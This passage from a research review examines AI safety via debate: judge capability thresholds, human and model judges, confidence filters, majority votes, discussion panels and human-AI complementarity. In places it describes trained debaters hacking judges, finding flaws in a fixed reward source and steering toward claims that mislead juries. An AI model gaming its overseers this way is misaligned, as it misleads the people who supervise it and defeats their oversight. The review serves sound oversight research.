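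It is less clear that the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a test that needs less compute than training. The researchers drew many answers from a model and kept those the judge liked best. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the loss. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early trials that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, so it may miss tricks that develop gradually in training. Arcadia's main comparison also used only 28 questions.

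An opponent may help mainly by slowing judge hacking. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge identified a picture from 4 of its 36 parts. Accuracy fell as a lone adviser selected parts more strongly to suit the judge, but it stayed level in debate. Debate was still hardly better than advice from an agent that did not select at all, although the 2018 analogy with complexity theory had suggested a much larger benefit.

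### How good the judge has to be

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) provide some evidence on Irving and Askell's threshold conjecture. They compared five pairs of models without training any of them. In debate, one model answered a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In consultancy, the first model defended its answer alone. The table gives debate's lead over consultancy on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally. Its last column shows how often the judge had checked the claims when it reached a correct verdict.

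| Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Debate's lead over consultancy | Judge checked claims: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

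*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' summary of their paper for a wider audience, says that debate helped judges above a "capabilities threshold". The paper reports more specifically that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that credited the program with a nonexistent special rule for zero, and dismissed the objection.

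These results support only half of the conjecture. The two judges that did not benefit from debate did no worse with it, so there is no sign here that debate magnified their faults. Five pairs are too few to locate a threshold. The logic problems were also much harder than the programming ones, so the judges' scores on the two are not comparable. Kenton's weakened judge gained more from an added reply than the normal one did, which does not fit a simple rule that better judges benefit more. But that judge was an able model with little room to reason, and it may still have been able to follow a good objection.

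### From model judges to people

Some of the tricks would probably fail with people. A person is unlikely to mistake a debater's comment for their own opinion, and someone who sees the same furious criticism in every debate may learn to discount it. The judges in these training runs could not learn during training because the researchers kept them fixed. According to the title of Carro and colleagues' paper, people corrected their judgements through debate while weaker AI models did not, so model judges may make debate look worse than it is.

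The model experiments were easy in other respects. Nearly all used mathematics, code or puzzles with definite answers, on which the judges had no political or personal convictions, so they did not test belief bias. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be harder to spot on questions of value or taste. They also note that their judge and debaters were closely related models, and that the differences between people and a far more capable AI may cause other kinds of failure.

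Debaters could also learn the weaknesses of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. People give fewer verdicts than models and can change their minds, so a debater would have less opportunity to learn their flaws directly. But the plan since 2018 has been for models to do most of the judging. Wells and colleagues suggest training those models to match people on questions that people can settle, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the rules and audit the results. Debaters would then be trained against a model that imitates human judgement, with both the errors it learned from people and others of its own.

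## Choosing, training and combining judges

Developers can choose the people whose verdicts a model judge learns from, train those people, and combine their answers. Irving and colleagues suggested all three in 2018. Researchers have since tried some ways of choosing and combining judges on debates, but much of the evidence for these methods comes from other tasks.

### Choosing judges

Irving and colleagues cited two studies suggesting that belief bias affects some people less than others. Stanovich and West (1997) linked cognitive ability and open-mindedness to judging arguments independently of prior belief. Torrens and colleagues (1999) found less belief bias in people who came up with more alternative ways of picturing an argument's premises. Neither study involved a debate. In a debate, the opposing debater can supply an alternative the judge missed, so a trait that matters when people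 reason alone may matter less.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell found a more hopeful example in forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so their success was not just luck. Their skill came from particular methods, and it improved with practice and when they worked in teams. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

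Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but debate judges may not, so Irving and Askell wanted ways to pick good judges without known answers. For example, researchers could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time. They would still need questions with known answers to check that the method works, and choosing people who agree with other judges could favor those who make the same mistakes. Unlike world events, a trained debater also adapts to the person making the judgment, which makes judging debates harder than forecasting.

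Picking experts in the subject as judges may not work. Irving and Askell noted that expertise can reduce bias, but that political experts may forecast worse than other people and that expertise often fails to carry over to new subjects. They thought skill at weighing arguments might still carry over.

The recent experiments on prior belief were not designed to measure each judge's skill. Carro's participants judged one debate each, which is too few to tell skill from luck. Rahman's participants completed about nine each on average, all about COVID-19. Even 20 debates per person would not reliably separate better judges from worse ones. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run has a 25% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right, the average score of someone who is right 70% of the time.

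The evidence for choosing judges by their general views is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19 were about equally accurate after a debate, so picking people with mainstream views would have gained almost nothing. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 70.2% of the judges who held the true general view chose the true statement after the debate, compared with 44.4% of those who held the false one, although the second group had improved more, from 20.0%. The general views in that experiment bore much more directly on the specific statements than the COVID-19 views did. Selecting judges this way also requires knowing which general view is true.

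### Confidence as a filter

Developers could instead keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after the debate. Of all the verdicts in the pool they analyzed, 61.3% were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those at 85 or above. The higher threshold left only 27.6% of the verdicts, fewer than 100, so the 75.0% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

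A filter like this could work better in training, where developers can discard some debates, than when someone needs an answer to a particular question. It would also leave out the questions that people find hardest, which may be the ones where AI most needs supervision.

In the same experiment, confidence could also be misleading. The average confidence of judges who listened to a single consultant rose from 57.4 to 73.4, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, judges who held the false general view were a little more confident than those who held the true one (69.6 against 66.2), despite being far less accurate. Confidence may help to sort verdicts that people reached in the same way, but a confident verdict is not necessarily reliable. If developers discarded low-confidence verdicts, training would also reward debaters for making judges confident in their favor.

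Rahman's judges were overconfident too, especially when they gave ratings above 80. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so debate made their confidence more realistic. But 70.1% of the verdicts after debate were right, and a judge with that accuracy who reported 70% confidence every time would have scored a better 0.21, so developers would need to correct people's ratings before treating them as probabilities.

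### Training and instructions

The best evidence Irving and Askell had for training judges also came from forecasting, where brief lessons in probability still improved people's predictions one or two years later. They listed methods to try, including practice, peer review, tournaments, and argument mapping (diagramming how claims support one another). Neither Carro nor Rahman and their colleagues compared trained judges with untrained ones, so their results do not show how much these methods would help. Training may also have to cover more than general reasoning, because a lesson on common fallacies might help against a debater that uses them but not against one that exploits a judge's false belief about the subject.

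An easier option is to change the judges' instructions. Irving and colleagues cited work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2014), who studied the difference between asking what is known about a disputed subject and asking what a person believes. A question about belief can prompt people to express loyalty to a group, even if they know what the evidence shows. Debate judges could likewise be told to decide which answer the evidence supports. This would help only judges who know, or can recognise, what the evidence supports, and would do little for someone sincerely mistaken about, say, supersonic aircraft.

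More time might also help, but the psychology research that Irving and colleagues reviewed gave mixed results on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, notes that judges who spend longer on each verdict produce fewer of them. It cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, since extra thought changes little in either case. Whether people do this when they judge AI is an open question. Paying judges might also make them more careful, but Recchia's experiment could not show this because its bonus did not reward correct answers.

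### When a majority vote helps

Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, each judge is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge if *p* is above one half, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. If *p* is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches zero as the number grows.

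With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Carro's single judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, and the majority of three independent judges of that quality would be right 61.3% of the time. Before the debate, single judges were right 41.3% of the time, and the majority of three would be right only 37.1% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy slowly when judges are barely better than chance, and it would take about 70 judges with the post-debate accuracy to reach 90%.

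Even that assumes the judges make different mistakes. Suppose instead that each judge has an 80% chance of being right on 60% of questions, but only a 24% chance on the other 40%, where most people share a misconception. A single judge is still right 57.6% of the time. But three judges now reach only 59.6%, and adding more leaves accuracy at about 60%, because a large crowd is almost always wrong on the questions where the misconception is common. Debaters trained to exploit systematic errors would steer towards those questions.

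Carro and colleagues used verdicts that 216 people had already given individually to calculate how they would have voted in groups. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. In the weighted version, more confident judges' votes counted for more. The table compares these votes with the two experiments in which judges held a discussion after the debate. For the discussions, the figures are the share of individual judges who were right.

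| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Debate improves the accuracy of majority votes the most, by nearly 20 points, but this is partly an effect of voting itself. Taking the majority of three judges lowers accuracy that starts below 50% and raises accuracy that ends above it, which makes the gain larger. If independent judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of 16 points, their majority would improve from 37.1% to 61.3%, a gain of 24. After the debate, though, the majority would be less than four points more accurate than a single judge.

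The final figures are a better guide to what voting adds. Carro's published percentages imply that 58.6% of the 324 people who read a debate and answered its question were right before any discussion. The jury theorem, which assumes that people's errors are independent, predicts that a majority of three such people would be right 62.8% of the time, almost the same as the 62.5% that the groups achieved. However, the groups included only some of those people, and 72 groups are too few to show that their errors were independent. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, because it produced only 47 correct groups instead of 45.

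Carro and colleagues also separated the groups by what most of their members believed about the general topic. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members held the true view, and 41.7% of the time where most held the false view. Debate had roughly doubled accuracy in the groups with the false view, from 19.4%, but voting did not eliminate the effect of a misconception that most members shared.

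### Discussion among judges

Judges who talk to each other can share reasons as well as votes. In Carro's experiment, groups of two to four people who had read the same debate discussed it online for 3 to 10 minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. As with consultancy, their average confidence rose, from 65.8 to 71.1, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The panels of one person and two AI models did little better. People's accuracy rose by about three points during the discussion, which could easily be due to chance. These panels were also an odd test of a mixed jury, because the researchers assigned each model to argue for one of the two statements, which made the discussion partly a second debate.

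Discussion has worked well on other tasks. Navajas and colleagues (2018), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that one minute of discussion in small groups made a crowd's answers more accurate than independent answers. Navajas's participants estimated quantities and could move part of the way towards someone else's estimate, whereas Carro's judges had to choose between two statements. Carro's judges had also just read the same debate, so they may have had little new information to offer one another. Either difference could explain why discussion did not help them, but the experiment cannot show which one did.

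Experiments with panels of AI models show in more detail how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues told some models to start with the true general view and others with the false one, then had them judge debates in panels of three or seven. When the panels consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answers than those in the majority. In panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges did so during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 53.8%.

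Forced agreement also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer, and the 4.1% of cases where this happened could account for much of the fall. Increasing the panels from three members to seven made no reliable difference, as one would expect if copies of one model share errors.

More varied panels did better. When the researchers used several different models and gave them different demographic profiles, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In varied panels of seven, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer less often than those who were wrong (11.1% against 27.8%), while among the copies they abandoned it more often. Since the researchers changed the models and the profiles together, either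 could have caused the improvement. They did not test voting in varied panels.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that juries could protect debate against judge hacking, and Carro's panels were partly a response to them. But Carro's debaters had not been trained against the panels, and they argued for statements that the researchers had chosen. The results therefore concern average accuracy. A debater that could choose its claims might look for ones that mislead most of a jury, and these panels don't show how hard such claims would be to find.

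### Models in place of judges, or beside them

Rahman and colleagues tried replacing human judges with GPT-4o, giving it each participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and asking it to judge as that person would. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

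The persona judges were more accurate than people but imitated them poorly. They agreed with the human verdict on the same claim 66.1% of the time, while two judges with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, 67.9% of the time. Describing a person to a model may therefore not be enough to make it a good substitute for human judgement. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so the judge was no weaker than they were and may have been able to judge some claims correctly without the debate. In Carro's experiments, models instructed to hold particular beliefs ended up only about as accurate as people.

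Another possibility is to divide the work between people and AI. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rishub Jain, studied fact-checking that used an AI's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings where it was not. The combination was more accurate than either people or AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which Jain co-wrote, reports a much larger test on 3,957 questions. The questions did not involve debates but covered related tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans or lies by an AI.

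Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the answers was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone, because confidence did not identify the model's mistakes reliably enough.

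People and the AI seemed to complement each other less when the AI helped. In one version, the model offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. People's overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the model divided the question into smaller parts and filled in most of them, people's accuracy on those questions fell by a similar amount, although their overall accuracy rose by two points. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect. The pattern resembles the one in Recchia's studies, where people tended to follow a model that was usually right.

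The same data give one reason to keep people on a panel. People's errors were less correlated with models' errors (0.41) than Claude Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A person would therefore add more independent information than a second model of similar accuracy, but the panel would need to collect the person's verdict before the models could influence it.

### What researchers still want to know

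Seven years after Irving and Askell's paper, many of their questions about judges remain on the research agenda. UK AISI credits them for a list that includes whether to weight verdicts by confidence, whether to pool several people's answers, and whether discussion beforehand helps. It distinguishes between giving less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure of and to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues tested something close to the first. The second requires a record of each judge's past verdicts, so it depends on the old question of whether good judgement in one subject predicts good judgement in another. UK AISI's list doesn't include that question or general training for judges.

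UK AISI also asks whether small changes to a debate produce very different verdicts, and says it knows of no earlier work on this with people. Another of its questions is how people can stay alert when they check a long stream of AI actions, nearly all of them harmless. A judge who does well in a ten-minute experiment may miss a rare failure at the end of a working day.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris and colleagues, May 2026) gives a broader list of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Two of them, biased judgement and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise, closely match the worries of 2018 and 2019. The other three are limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and disagreement about values. Voting can help with random mistakes about facts, but when people disagree about values, a majority vote shows only what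 most of them prefer.

Much of the relevant psychology may already exist. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, points out that decades of research have documented distortions in how people compare options. Researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, which is what a debate judge reads.
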